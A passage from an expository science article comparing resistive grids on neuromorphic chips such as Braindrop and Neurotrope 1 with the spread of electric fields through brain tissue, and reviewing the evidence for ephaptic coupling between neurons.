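Very small transistors vary so much that many neurons either always fire or never fire over the relevant range of inputs. Larger transistors match better, but they take up more space, and the neurons' thresholds cluster in the middle of the range. Neckar and colleagues used medium-sized transistors and gave each neuron six bits of memory to correct its gain and offset, or to switch it off. This took 38 per cent less silicon than relying on mismatch alone. Even so, 46 per cent of neurons in pools of 256, and 42 per cent in pools of 1,024, did not fire anywhere in the input range.

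Temperature is another problem because it shifts the thresholds and gains of individual neurons. A pool has more neurons than it needs, so the software can choose weights for which these shifts largely cancel. The circuits that smooth incoming spikes also vary in their time constants, which have a mean of 179 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 54 milliseconds. For one test in which the chip had to add up a signal over time, the team measured 72 of these circuits and corrected for each one's time constant.

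Neckar and colleagues put Braindrop's minimum energy use at 381 femtojoules (381 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per equivalent synaptic operation. They calculated this from measurements of the chip's digital components, for one tap point per eight neurons, 64 neurons per number in the input and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20. The operations are "equivalent" because they divided the chip's power by the number of operations that a network with a separate connection between every pair of neurons would need for the same signal quality, and Braindrop performs far fewer. For TrueNorth, an IBM digital chip that does have separate connections, they give 26 picojoules, about 68 times as much.

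The figure also leaves out static power, which the chip draws even when idle. Static power was 6 milliwatts, about 50 times the expected amount, and the team suspects a fault in a component that the manufacturer supplied. The mesh helps keep the figure low by reducing digital traffic, but so does a separate digital circuit that thins out the spikes.

### Neurotrope 1 and its medium

The designers of Zaghloul's retina had to wire thirteen types of cell individually. In *Topographic Map Formation by Silicon Growth Cones*, Taba and Boahen consider this approach less useful for the higher centres of the cortex, whose circuits are largely unknown and change with experience. They wanted a chip that could wire itself, so they took a rule for doing this from the developing brain.

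A growing axon ends in a growth cone, a tip that extends and retracts finger-like projections and steers by the chemicals around it. In Taba and Boahen's model, a neuron that fires releases a guidance chemical, which they call neurotropin, into its surroundings. The chemical diffuses until glial cells remove it or a growth cone binds it. A growth cone whose own axon is active compares the concentration at several points and moves towards the highest, taking the axon with it. Axons that fire together excite the same target neurons, so they move towards the same source and end up in the same place. Taba and Boahen mention nitric oxide and a protein called BDNF as possible biological equivalents of neurotropin.

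On the chip, the medium is the channel of a single transistor in the shape of a honeycomb. The diffusor retina used a separate transistor for each link between nodes, whereas here the channel itself is the mesh. The charge in it represents neurotropin, and Taba and Boahen describe the lattice as "representing a two-dimensional extracellular medium". It surrounds an array of 20 × 20 neurons, with 40 × 20 growth-cone circuits at its nodes. (Their later paper on the same chip gives 24 × 20 neurons and 48 × 20 growth cones.)

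When a neuron fires, circuits at the six nodes around it inject charge into the channel. Each circuit keeps a brief trace of recent spikes, so a burst releases more charge than the same number of isolated spikes. The charge spreads through the honeycomb. Some drains away through a leak that does not depend on activity, and circuits at the growth cones draw out the rest when spikes arrive there. Taba and Boahen limited this uptake so that it could never empty the channel completely. The growth cones measure only part of the charge that leaves, and the remainder goes to ground, which prevents a single spike from having too much influence.

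Taba and Boahen, in *Silicon Growth Cones Map Silicon Retina*, write the concentration of neurotropin at a point x′ as

n(x′) = Σ a(x) N(x − x′)

where a(x) is the activity of the target neuron at x, and N is a weight that decreases with distance. The sum runs over all the target neurons. The retina's grid computes a sum of the same kind, with light sensors as the sources. However, the equation has no term for uptake, while on the chip every active growth cone removes some of the charge that its neighbours would otherwise find.

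In *Balancing Guidance Range and Strength Optimizes Self-Organization by Silicon Growth Cones*, Taba and Boahen (2005) varied how far the charge spreads. A wider spread reached more distant growth cones but gave a weaker signal, and the chip produced its best maps at an intermediate setting.

### How a growth cone moves

Each growth cone sits at one node of the honeycomb and samples charge from that node and the three adjacent ones. The charge from each node collects on a separate capacitor. The capacitor whose node supplies charge fastest reaches a threshold first, and the circuit then resets all four. If that node is one of the neighbours, the chip sends out a request to move the growth cone there; otherwise, nothing further happens.

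The growth-cone circuits are fixed in the silicon, so the axons exist only as entries in a lookup table outside the chip. The table lists which growth-cone circuit receives each input cell's spikes. When a request arrives, a microcontroller swaps two entries, so each of the two input cells sends its spikes to the other's former site. Swapping keeps one axon at each site, which prevents all the axons from crowding around the same neuron. The strength of the connections never changes, so the system stores everything it learns in the table.

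Taba and Boahen tested whether this process could restore order to a scrambled map. In an orderly map, input cells that lie side by side send their axons to neighbouring places on the chip. They used 480 input cells and 480 sites, and abandoned the other 320 sites because electrical noise made the neurons there too excitable. They scrambled a perfect map with tens of thousands of swaps between neighbouring sites, which left only a loose overall order.

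They then activated the input cells in patches of 19 neighbours at random positions, to imitate the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across a developing retina. Each cell in a patch fired a burst of 8,192 spikes, and the system processed about 100 patches a minute. A refined map emerged after about 12,000 patches, or roughly two hours.

To measure the error, Taba and Boahen took the average distance on the chip between a cell's axon and those of its three nearest neighbours, which is 1 in a perfect map. The error fell quickly at first, as small groups of axons became ordered, then slowly, because groups that had formed in the wrong place had to break up before the map could improve further. When the team started from a perfect map instead, the error rose to about 10. The medium therefore makes a rough map more orderly, but it leaves the axons of neighbouring cells about ten times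 as far apart as in a perfect map.

The size of the patches partly explains this. In another test, Taba and Boahen fixed every axon in a perfect map except one, and repeatedly activated the same patch for 800 minutes. The free axon wandered around the area of the patch without settling at its centre. All the cells in a patch fire together, so their activity contains little information about where each belongs within it.

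In their later experiment, Taba and Boahen connected the chip to Zaghloul and Boahen's silicon retina and flashed spots of light at the retina. The growth cones began in random positions, and after about seven hours the map was visibly more orderly. When the spots were sometimes light and sometimes dark, the axons of cells that respond to light and those of cells that respond to darkness gathered on opposite sides of the chip. When each spot alternated between light and dark, the two kinds of axons formed overlapping maps.

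Variation between circuits that should have been identical was the main limit on Neurotrope 1's performance. One side of the chip received power unevenly, which made its neurons more excitable, and growth cones drifted towards that side regardless of the image. Braindrop can use such variation because its software first measures the neurons and then chooses weights to suit them. Neurotrope 1 has no such step, so the variation distorts the gradients that its growth cones follow.

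### A chemical, not a field

Neurotrope 1's lattice resembles the fluid between cells more closely than the other grids do, because firing neurons change a shared medium and other parts of the system respond. But the lattice models a diffusing chemical, which is the kind of influence that Rebollo and colleagues used a strip of Teflon to block in their brain slices.

An electric field shifts the membrane voltage of the cells within it, whether or not they are active. On Neurotrope 1, the charge in the lattice is not designed to affect any neuron's voltage. A growth cone samples the charge only when a spike arrives, then selects one of four positions. Neurons release charge and growth cones remove it regardless of what the microcontroller does, but the lattice influences which neurons fire only if the microcontroller acts on the growth cones' requests and changes the table.

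The chip has a second grid, an ordinary diffusor network that models the neurons' dendrites. This grid affects firing directly because it carries current from an arriving spike to nearby neurons. Taba and Boahen modeled spread outside the cells with the other grid, which does not act on the neurons' voltages.

The table compares the networks, including whether the circuits that receive a signal also change the medium that carries it. Cells in brain fluid do change it, since every cell that the field affects also adds currents to the field.

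| Chip and network | What spreads | What it stands for | Do receivers alter the medium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid, local grid | Current from incoming spikes | Branches of axons and dendrites within a patch of cortex | Not directly; a neuron's spikes return to the grid only through digital routing |
| Braindrop, mesh | Current from tap points | Local spread through dendrites, which gives each neuron a different mixture of inputs | Not directly; a neuron's spikes return to the mesh only through digital routing |
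| Neurotrope 1, diffusor network | Current from incoming spikes | Dendrites | Not directly; a neuron's spikes return to the network only through the off-chip table |
| Neurotrope 1, honeycomb lattice | Charge that firing neurons release | A guidance chemical in the extracellular medium | Yes; active growth cones remove charge, but their readings affect firing only through the off-chip table |

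## How current spreads outside neurons, and what it does to them

The fluid between neurons conducts in every direction, so current that leaves one cell can pass close to many others. Its effect on them depends on how far away they are, how many cells act together and which way those cells point.

### Sources and sinks

An excitatory synapse draws current out of the fluid, which makes it a sink, and the stretch of membrane that returns the current is a source. Let φ be the potential in the fluid, σ the conductivity of the tissue, and I the current that membranes add to each unit of volume, which is negative at a sink. By Ohm's law the current density is −σ∇φ. Charge does not pile up in the fluid, so the current flowing out of any small region must equal the current that the membranes inside it supply. Together these give

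∇·(σ∇φ) = −I

If the conductivity is the same everywhere, this becomes σ∇²φ = −I, which has the same Laplacian as the equation for a silicon retina's grid. But it has no term for leakage to ground, so the fluid has no length constant.

The simplest case is a single point that supplies a total current I. At a distance r, the current has spread over a sphere of area 4πr². Dividing by that area and by σ gives the field, I/(4πσr²), and adding up the field from far away to r gives the potential:

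φ = I/(4πσr)

A current of 1 nanoampere in tissue with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre produces a potential of about 2.7 microvolts at 0.1 millimetres from the source and a tenth of that at 1 millimetre. The field at 0.1 millimetres is about 0.027 volts per metre. Buzsáki and colleagues treat this formula as the basis for calculating the potential around any active membrane, because the contributions of separate sources add.

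A neuron, however, is never a source on its own. Charge cannot build up inside it, so whatever current enters at one place must leave at another, and the currents across its whole membrane sum to zero at every moment. (This includes the current that charges the membrane, which pushes ions away from the outer surface without any ion crossing.) From a distance, the source and the sink nearly cancel. If they lie a short distance d apart, the potential far away is approximately

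φ = I d cos θ/(4πσr²)

where θ is the angle between the line that joins them and the direction to the point of measurement. The potential now falls as 1/r² and the field as 1/r³. If the 1-nanoampere source has a matching sink 0.2 millimetres away, the potential 1 millimetre along their axis is about 0.05 microvolts, a fifth of what the source alone would produce. At 2 millimetres it is only a tenth. Directly to the side, at equal distances from both, it is zero.

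Real brain tissue may be less uniform than these formulas assume. Buzsáki and colleagues report disagreement over whether it conducts equally well in all directions, whether its conductivity varies from place to place, and whether it also stores charge like a capacitor.

Researchers also use the equation in reverse to locate currents from recorded potentials. Along three evenly spaced electrodes far from a source, the potential changes by almost the same amount between each neighboring pair. If the middle electrode is beside an active synapse, the two changes differ, and researchers can use the difference to estimate the current entering or leaving the fluid there. This helps them avoid mistaking a distant source for a local one.

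### Why some brain regions produce strong fields

The potentials around a single neuron are tiny, but many neurons in the cortex have the same orientation. The most common type, the pyramidal cell, has a long dendrite that runs towards the surface of the brain, parallel to those of its neighbours. When many of these cells take in current near the surface and release it lower down, their source-sink pairs all point the same way.

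In an idealised sheet of such cells, much wider than it is thick, the returning current flows straight through the fluid from one side to the other instead of fanning out. The field inside the sheet is then the current per unit area divided by σ, and it is the same across the sheet's thickness. A field of 1 volt per metre requires 0.3 microamperes per square millimetre. Cortex has very roughly 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre, so 3 picoamperes from each would be enough if they all acted together.

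If the cells act independently, their contributions mostly cancel. The sum of N independent fluctuations grows only as the square root of N, so 10,000 such cells produce about a hundredth of the field they would produce if synchronized. Timing also explains why spikes contribute less to the field than their large currents suggest. The strongest fields from a spike last less than two milliseconds, according to Buzsáki and colleagues, and neighbouring neurons rarely fire so close together in time. Synaptic currents last longer and overlap more easily.

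Neither alignment nor synchrony alone is enough to produce a large field. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a single, very regular layer of large Purkinje cells, but its fields are normally small because its computations are mostly local and do not require many cells to act together. Large potentials appear when input from elsewhere synchronises these cells. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fields are weaker in humans than in rodents because the cells are less well aligned. The cell bodies of a rodent's pyramidal cells occupy only a few rows. In humans they are staggered, so currents leaving some cell bodies oppose currents entering the dendrites of neighbouring cells, and part of the field cancels.

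In *Decoupling Measurements and Processes*, van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues compile measurements of the brain's own fields and of the applied fields that affect neurons. One volt per metre equals one millivolt per millimetre, the unit that many physiologists prefer.

| Situation | Field, in volts per metre |
|---|---|
| Epileptic discharges in the hippocampus | Up to nearly 70 |
| Sharp waves and ripples, brief bursts of activity in the healthy hippocampus | 2 to 20 |
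| Slow waves in the cortex | About 1 to 2 |
| Applied field needed to make a quiet neuron fire | 20 to 100 |
| Weakest applied fields reported to shift the timing of spikes | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The healthy cortex produces fields too weak to make a resting neuron fire, but stronger than the weakest fields known to alter the timing of an active neuron's spikes. Most of the evidence that fields act back on neurons concerns this effect on timing.

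### Applying the brain's own field strengths

In deep sleep, the cortex alternates slowly between periods of activity, called Up states, and periods of near silence, called Down states. Slices of ferret visual cortex produce a similar rhythm in a dish. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, exposed such slices to weak fields between two electrodes. The review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* gives the range of their constant fields as 0.5 to 4 volts per metre. These constant fields sped up the rhythm, mainly by shortening the Down states. When the field alternated at about the slice's own frequency, the Up states became more regular and kept time with the field. In Fröhlich and McCormick's computer model, slightly shifting the voltage of many synaptically connected neurons at once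 reproduced these effects.

They then calculated the applied field from the slice's own activity in real time. A field that imitated the one the slice would produce in a living brain made the rhythm stronger and more regular, and a field of opposite polarity disrupted it. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, Ole Paulsen, a neuroscientist who was not involved, says the second result is the important one because it shows that the slice's own field contributes to its synchrony. The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, because a field that opposes the rhythm could weaken it even if the slice's own field did nothing. Rebollo and colleagues' cut slices come closer to a direct test, since the only field acting on one half was the one the other half produced.

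In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) studied how fields affect individual cells. They placed up to twelve fine glass pipettes around one neuron in a slice of rat cortex. One pipette, usually 50 to 150 micrometres from the cell body, injected an alternating current into the fluid, while others recorded the potential inside the cell and just outside it. The researchers blocked the synapses with drugs, so any change in membrane voltage had to come from the field.

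A field of about 3 volts per metre moved the membrane voltage by 0.16 millivolts when it alternated once a second, and by 0.14 millivolts at 100 cycles a second. A resting neuron needs a rise of about 25 millivolts to fire, far more than any of the fields produced. The team therefore injected a steady current into 25 cells, which made them fire a few times a second, and applied the field again. The field changed the timing of the spikes but had little effect on their number. At one cycle a second, 0.74 volts per metre was enough for a statistically detectable effect, while at 30 cycles a second it took 5.6 volts per metre.

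Even so small a push can shift a spike. If a neuron's voltage takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 millivolts to threshold, an extra 0.5 millivolts brings the spike forward by 5 milliseconds. Still, the spikes followed the field only loosely. On a scale from 0 (spikes spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all spikes at the same point in the cycle), the slowest field gave a value of 0.05 at its weakest and 0.15 at its strongest, nearly 6 volts per metre. When the team recorded from four neighbouring cells at once, all four tended to spike in the same part of the cycle, although no synapse connected them. A shared field can therefore slightly coordinate neurons without making any of them fire.

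Weak fields affect neurons in living brains as well as in slices, which lack most of a neuron's normal inputs. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* reports that applied fields below 0.5 volts per metre synchronized the firing of neurons with the stimulation in three ferrets. The effect depended on the brain's existing rhythm.

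A repeating field can increase or reduce synchrony among neurons. *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves* reports applying fields of 0.3 to 8 volts per metre, at 0.05 to 10 Hz, to 37 slices of cortex with a spontaneous slow rhythm. The effect depended on the field's strength and on its frequency relative to the slice's own, and some combinations broke up the synchrony. A network model of spiking neurons reproduced the range of responses. The brain's own field arises from the rhythm it acts on, so the two frequencies match, which favours reinforcement over disruption.

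### Waves that cross without synapses

In some preparations, activity spreads from cell to cell even after drugs have blocked the synapses. Qiu and colleagues studied such waves in the mouse hippocampus (*Can Neural Activity Propagate by Endogenous Electrical Field?*, 2015). The waves moved at about 0.1 metres a second, which is too fast for drifting ions and too slow for ordinary conduction along axons. Their fields measured 2.5 to 5 volts per metre. Applying a field that opposed the wave slowed it greatly. In the team's simulations, fields of similar strength could carry a wave through layers of cells at about the same speed.

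The wave of activity travels at this speed because each group of cells takes time to respond and produce a field strong enough to recruit the next. A change in potential itself crosses the tissue almost at once.

Chiang and colleagues found in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice* (2019) that slow waves could spread without chemical synapses or gap junctions. Applied fields no stronger than the tissue's own could change or block the waves' progress. When the team cut a slice all the way through, the waves still crossed the cut if the two pieces lay close together, but not if they were several hundred micrometres apart. This is hard to explain by any route through the cells, though a drug-treated slice is very different from a working brain. The cells were also unusually excitable and lay close together in parallel rows, conditions under which the equations predict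 the strongest effect.

Van Bree and colleagues suggest that speed could help to distinguish the influence of signals along axons from that of ephaptic waves in intact tissue. They give speeds of about 0.3 metres a second for the axonal signals and 0.1 for the ephaptic waves. If both are present in a regular rhythm, they should reinforce each other at some distances and not at others.

Individual cells can also influence each other strongly if they are close enough. Buzsáki and colleagues argue that single spikes are generally too brief and too weak to affect neighbouring neurons much, but *Ephaptic Coupling Promotes Synchronous Firing of Cerebellar Purkinje Cells* (Han and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception. In awake mice, many neighbouring Purkinje cells fired within a millisecond of each other, and the synchrony depended on neither chemical synapses nor gap junctions. A spike in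 one cell changed the potential near its neighbour's axon enough to open sodium channels there, which starts a spike if the neighbour is almost ready to fire. The cerebellum thus has some of the clearest ephaptic coupling between neighbours even though its large-scale fields are weak, so a weak signal at a distant electrode is a poor guide to the potentials a few micrometres from a membrane.

The evidence now extends to insects. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, cites work by Lee and colleagues (2025) on the taste neurons of fruit flies, in which one ion channel sets how sensitive the cells are to ephaptic influence. A human version of the channel, HCN2, could replace the fly's own. McFadden, who identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, concludes that this form of communication is ancient and widespread. The experiment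 supports a narrower claim, because a fly's taste neurons sit together in tiny hairs that confine the current between them. The strength of their coupling is therefore a poor guide to what happens in the open tissue of the cortex. Similarly, in simulations by Jæger and Tveito (2026), one neuron could make another fire only when the fluid between them conducted unusually badly.

### Electric fields and working memory

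Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller make the most ambitious claims about fields in a healthy brain. They propose that fields help keep a memory stable while the neurons that represent it change from one trial to the next, and that fields coordinate the brain regions that share the memory.

The recordings come from two macaques. Each monkey saw a target at one of six positions around a circle, remembered the position for three-quarters of a second, and then looked towards it. Arrays of 32 electrodes recorded the potential in two frontal regions that help control eye movements. Pinotsis and Miller used only the slower part of the signal, the local field potential. This is a voltage at a set of points, and researchers must still use it to work out the field in the surrounding tissue and the membrane voltages of the cells.

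Pinotsis and Miller compared "neural activity" with "the electric field", both of which they calculated from the same electrode recordings. They fitted one model to the recorded potentials to estimate how the average membrane voltage varied across a patch of cortex. They then used a second model, which treated the patch as a cylinder of parallel fibres, to calculate the field that those voltages would produce outside it.

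In work published in 2022, the calculated fields for a given remembered position varied less from trial to trial than the calculated activity did. This could mean that the field preserves the memory while the cells drift, but it could also arise because a field sums the contributions of many cells, and such a sum tends to vary less than its parts. An experimenter could use this stability to decode the memory, but the result does not show that neurons use it.

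In the next study, published in 2023, Pinotsis and Miller tested whether the field affects the cells by adding a term to the model through which the outside potential altered the membrane voltage. The term improved the fit to new data for four of the six positions in one region and two of the six in the other. The fit did not improve where the model predicted large effects, which they attribute to the model being valid only for small fluctuations. Van Bree and colleagues count the result as support for ephaptic coupling but note that it did not hold in all conditions.

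Pinotsis and Miller also tested whether the field predicts neural activity better than the activity predicts the field. They adapted Granger causality, which normally tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. They replaced time with space, testing whether knowing the field improved predictions of activity at a neighbouring location. In one example, the score was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 in the opposite direction. They conclude that the field guides the neurons.

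That inference is weak. In the model, the field at each point depends on activity across the whole patch, so it contains information about neighbouring locations and could predict activity there even if no neuron responded to it. Better prediction also doesn't show that the field affects memory, and nobody changed the monkeys' fields to test that.

The comparison between the two regions has a similar weakness. Pinotsis and Miller measured how the patterns for the six positions differed from one another in each region, then compared the two sets of differences. Only the calculated fields gave a statistically significant match. Yet by the same measure of distance, the two regions were further apart for the fields (about 0.5) than for the recorded potentials (about 0.2). A significant match for the fields but not for the potentials does not establish that the fields match better. The studies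 make it plausible that fields contribute to working memory, but the evidence that they do comes mainly from the models.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

Sceptics doubt that the field matters because the voltages are so small. The 0.16 millivolts that Anastassiou's team measured is less than the random fluctuation of 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts in a pyramidal cell with its synapses blocked. In a living brain, thousands of active synapses add much larger fluctuations. On this view, the field may follow the brain's activity closely without adding to what the synapses already do. Weiss and Faber, in *Field effects in the CNS play functional roles*, accept that fields affect neurons in epilepsy but describe their function in the healthy brain as less clear.

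A weak field can affect a network because it acts on many cells at once. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have independent voltage noise of 2 millivolts. The noise in their average is only about 0.06 millivolts, so a shared shift of 0.16 millivolts can be detected in the group although it is lost in the noise of any one cell. Synapses between the cells can then amplify the shift, as in Fröhlich and McCormick's model. This explains why networks respond to weaker fields than an isolated neuron does. Averaging reduces the noise this much only if the noise is independent, which is only partly true in cortex, where neighbouring cells share many inputs.

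A second difficulty with the idea that fields carry information of their own is that the cortex produces strong fields only when many of its neurons already act together, usually because synapses have synchronized them. The field can then tighten or prolong their rhythm, but it adds little when cells fire independently. Its influence should be greatest in deep sleep and seizures, and smallest when activity is most varied.

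Studies of behaviour do not settle whether the brain's own electric fields influence its neurons. Van Bree and colleagues describe an experiment in which alternating currents applied over the frontal and parietal regions of the human brain changed reaction times in a memory task at 6 cycles a second, but not at 35. The effect depended on the relative timing of the currents at the two sites. They warn that applying this result to the brain's own fields requires several further assumptions, because applied fields may differ from them in strength and shape and may act through a different mechanism. They give a "preliminary and tentative yes" to whether the brain's fields influence its neurons, and leave open whether the fields influence behaviour.

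They also point out that the answer may differ between circuits. A field affects a neuron most when it runs along the cell's long axis, so a circuit whose cells lie across the field could be protected from it. As far as they know, nobody has looked for such arrangements systematically.

Evidence so far suggests that fields in the healthy cortex can shift spike timing by a few milliseconds and help regulate slow rhythms. Supporting the stronger claim that they determine what the cortex computes would require an experiment that changes the field without altering the synapses.

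### Foil, wires and mica

Physiologists attempted something close to that experiment in the 1950s to test a theory proposed by Wolfgang Köhler. Köhler was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which holds that we perceive whole forms and not collections of separate parts. He proposed that when a person sees a shape, steady currents flow through the visual cortex as through any continuous conductor, in a pattern that corresponds to the shape. If he was right, distorting the currents should distort what an animal sees.

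Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes (1951), in *An Examination of the Electrical Field Theory of Cerebral Integration*, tried to short-circuit the currents in the visual cortex. They laid strips of gold foil on the cortex of one trained primate and pushed gold pins into that of another. Metal conducts far better than brain tissue, so they expected the current to flow through the gold and the pattern of current to collapse. Both animals could still tell apart the visual patterns they had learned before the operation.

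Roger Sperry's group went further, using cats that had learned to pick out a triangle from other shapes, some of them very similar to it. In *Visual Pattern Perception Following Subpial Slicing and Tantalum Wire Implantations in the Visual Cortex*, Sperry, Miner and Myers (1955) made criss-crossing cuts through the visual cortex in some animals and embedded many short pieces of tantalum wire in others to short-circuit currents. In *Pattern Perception Following Insertion of Mica Plates into Visual Cortex*, Sperry and Miner (1955) inserted thin plates of mica, an insulator, to block currents running sideways through the cortex. After surgery, the cats could still make difficult discriminations between shapes.

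Köhler replied that these obstacles might not have changed the currents the way the experimenters assumed. When current from salty fluid reaches a metal surface, charge collects there and soon opposes further flow, a process called polarisation. A steady current would then pass around the metal instead of through it. Current could also flow around an insulating plate, distorting the pattern nearby but leaving much of it intact elsewhere.

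A rough calculation supports him about the foil. Gold in salt solution has a capacitance of about 20 microfarads per square centimetre. Given the resistance of brain tissue, a strip a few millimetres long would polarise within a few milliseconds. The foil could have short-circuited very fast signals, but it would hardly have affected steady currents or slow waves.

The reply works less well for the cats, because cuts, wires and plates in many places should have distorted a detailed map of sideways currents even if current found its way around each of them. A theory in which that map is the perceived shape predicts that the cats would see distorted shapes, so their performance is strong evidence against it. Their performance is much weaker evidence against the kind of ephaptic coupling found since, because the fields that act most strongly on pyramidal cells run along the cells' length, between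 the cortex's surface and its deeper layers. An upright mica plate hardly blocks current in that direction.

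## Whether a grid reproduces extracellular spread

A resistive grid and the fluid between neurons both obey Ohm's law and conserve charge, and can reach many receivers without a separate wire to each. In Neurogrid, the grid spreads one incoming spike to about a hundred neurons. If cortex is 2 millimetres thick and has 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre, a sphere 0.1 millimetres in radius contains about 200 neurons. A change of potential at the sphere's centre reaches all of them through the fluid.

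The best argument for the resemblance is that neuroscientists themselves replace the fluid with resistors when they simulate it.

### Resistor lattices as models of tissue

Epilepsy research gave neuroscientists an early reason to simulate neurons that interact through the extracellular fluid. Hippocampal neurons treated with a convulsant drug burst together because they excite one another through synapses, which synchronises them to within tens of milliseconds. But the recorded potential has regular, comb-like peaks, which suggests that neighbouring cells fire within about a millisecond of each other. *Computer simulations indicate that electrical field effects contribute to the shape* (Traub, Dudek and colleagues, 1985) reports that extracellular currents could explain this finer synchrony in a model with working synapses. The result supports electrical interaction through the medium, but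 it doesn't test how well a grid represents that medium.

In *A Model of the Effects of Applied Electric Fields on Neuronal Synchronization*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2005) placed two-compartment model neurons in a resistive array, so the cells could influence one another through the array as well as through synapses, and then applied an external field.

*Admittance Method for Estimating Local Field Potentials* (Bingham, Paknahad and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger lattice for a slice of rat dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The model has 50,000 cells and about 12 million synapses in a three-dimensional mesh of resistors. The resistances are derived from the measured resistivity of tissue, 3.8 ohm-metres, which gives a cube 40 micrometres on a side a resistance of 95,000 ohms between opposite faces. Current from the neurons enters the mesh, and a computer solves for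 the voltage at every node. Bingham and colleagues validated the mesh against the formula for a point source in a uniform medium.

A lattice should match that formula closely. In a very large cubic lattice of equal resistors R, injecting a current I at one node produces a voltage of about 0.086 IR at each adjacent node. The formula gives 0.080 IR, so the lattice voltage there is about 8 per cent too high, and the error shrinks with distance.

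The mesh connects to ground only at its outer surface. Bingham and colleagues enlarged it to 142 per cent of the box that enclosed the neurons, so that potentials from the outermost currents fell by more than 95 per cent before reaching the edge. Resistors can therefore reproduce the spread of potential in tissue, at least where the tissue behaves like a resistor. The grids in silicon retinas differ from this lattice in several ways, most of them important.

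### How quickly the signal fades

A silicon retina's grid leaks at every node, which gives it a length constant. But the potential in tissue falls as 1/r around a single source and as 1/r² around a source and a matching sink. The table compares the potential at ten units of distance with that at one unit. For the leaky grids, the unit is the length constant.

| Arrangement | Potential at 10 units, as a fraction of the potential at 1 unit |
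|---|---|
| Leaky row | 0.0001 |
| Leaky flat sheet | 0.00004 |
| Tissue, single source | 0.1 |
| Tissue, source and sink close together | 0.01 |
| Leak-free flat sheet, single source, grounded 100 units away | 0.5 |
| Leak-free flat sheet, source and sink close together | 0.1 |

Over short distances the curves are harder to tell apart. Between one and two units, the potential falls to 0.37 of its value on a leaky row, and to 0.25 around a source-sink pair in tissue. A designer could choose a length constant that roughly imitates tissue between near neighbours, but the match would fail further out. Distant cells can matter in tissue because the number of cells at a given distance grows as the square of that distance. This can offset the 1/r² fall if the cells act together and their arrangement does not make them cancel. On a leaky grid, nodes ten length constants away have almost no effect,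 however many of them act together.

A leaky sheet confines the signal too tightly to match extracellular spread, but removing the leak leaves the signal too weakly confined. Current in a flat sheet spreads over a circle instead of a sphere, so the field falls as 1/r and the potential falls as the logarithm of distance. A logarithm never levels off, so the voltage depends on where the sheet ends. If the edge is grounded 100 units from the source, the voltage at 10 units is half the voltage at 1 unit. If the edge is 1,000 units away, the ratio is two-thirds.

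A source-sink pair in a leak-free sheet produces a potential that falls as 1/r, like that of a single source in tissue. A designer could get the 1/r² falloff of a pair in tissue by placing two opposed pairs side by side, but the potential would then change sign four times around them instead of twice. A three-dimensional lattice produces the 1/r² falloff with a single pair and only two sign changes.

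The two media also respond differently to a change in conductance. Reducing the conductance of every lateral link in a leaky grid to a quarter halves the length constant, so the signal fades over a shorter distance. If the conductivity of tissue falls to a quarter, the same currents produce four times the potential at every distance, and the shape of the decay does not change.

### Where the current returns

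The leak also determines where current returns. The grid equation can be rearranged as

g∇²V = −G(Vᵢₙ − V)

which has the same form as the tissue equation, with G(Vᵢₙ − V) as the current that each node supplies. If one sensor has a signal and the others read zero, current enters the grid at the lit node and leaves through the conductances of the nodes around it. The grid as a whole therefore has balanced sources and sinks, but the sinks surround the source on every side. At a distance they cancel it in all directions, and the signal fades exponentially. Some neurons produce a similar effect, because a cell whose dendrites spread evenly in all directions has almost no field far away.

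*Characterization of the Influence of Applied Extracellular Fields on Epileptiform Activities* (O'Reilly, 1994) describes how a firing pyramidal cell draws current out of the surrounding fluid at its cell body and returns it through its dendrites. Most of the current flows back through the fluid, but some passes through neighbouring cells, entering at their dendrites and leaving at their cell bodies. This raises the membrane voltage at those cell bodies and brings the cells closer to firing. Rebollo and colleagues found that the influence between their cut pieces of cortex was compatible with interaction between dipoles, or source-sink pairs.

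The diffusor retina shows that a grid can have a limited reach even without a membrane leak. *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses* sets the membrane conductances to zero in its simplified equations. The equation for the cone grid can be written as a∇²C = H − I, which again has the form of the tissue equation. Light supplies the current I, and the horizontal cells remove the current H. Over the whole grid, the horizontal cells remove as much extra current as the light supplies, but they do so evenly around the lit cone. The response still dies away within a few multiples of the fourth root of ab.

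### Nodes and volumes

A grid has voltages only at its nodes, while the fluid around brain cells is continuous. A finer mesh comes closer to a continuous medium, so the spacing alone is not a serious objection. *Dentate gyrus granule cell activation following extracellular electrical stimulation* (Farzad, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses elements as small as 10 micrometres to resolve axons and as large as 640 micrometres in the surrounding tissue.

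The mesh must still be fine compared with the neurons. Bingham and colleagues tested links from 40 to 180 micrometres long. For currents that fall between nodes, they tested both splitting the current among nearby nodes and shifting it to a single node. With shifting and 180-micrometre links, a source and a sink 100 micrometres apart can land on the same node and cancel, so the neuron adds nothing to the field.

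A greater difference is the number of points at which each receiver connects to the medium. A pixel in a silicon retina connects to one node, whereas Bingham and colleagues divide each neuron into 200 to 300 compartments and calculate the potential outside each one from the eight nearest nodes. Their model can therefore raise the membrane voltage at one end of a cell while lowering it at the other.

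In Mead and Mahowald's retina chip, the output is proportional to Vᵢₙ − V, which by the grid equation equals −L²∇²V. It therefore measures how sharply the grid voltage curves at each node. Physiologists make a similar calculation with three electrodes to locate currents. The output cannot detect a steady slope, because the curvature is zero when the voltage rises by the same amount from each node to the next. But a pyramidal cell lying along such a slope would have its membrane voltage shifted at both ends.

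A signal that spreads twice as far reaches four times as many neurons on a two-dimensional chip, but eight times as many in three-dimensional tissue.

### Fast and slow signals

Each node of a grid has capacitance, so rapid changes fade sooner than slow ones. On a long row with a time constant τ, a signal that alternates f times a second has the length constant

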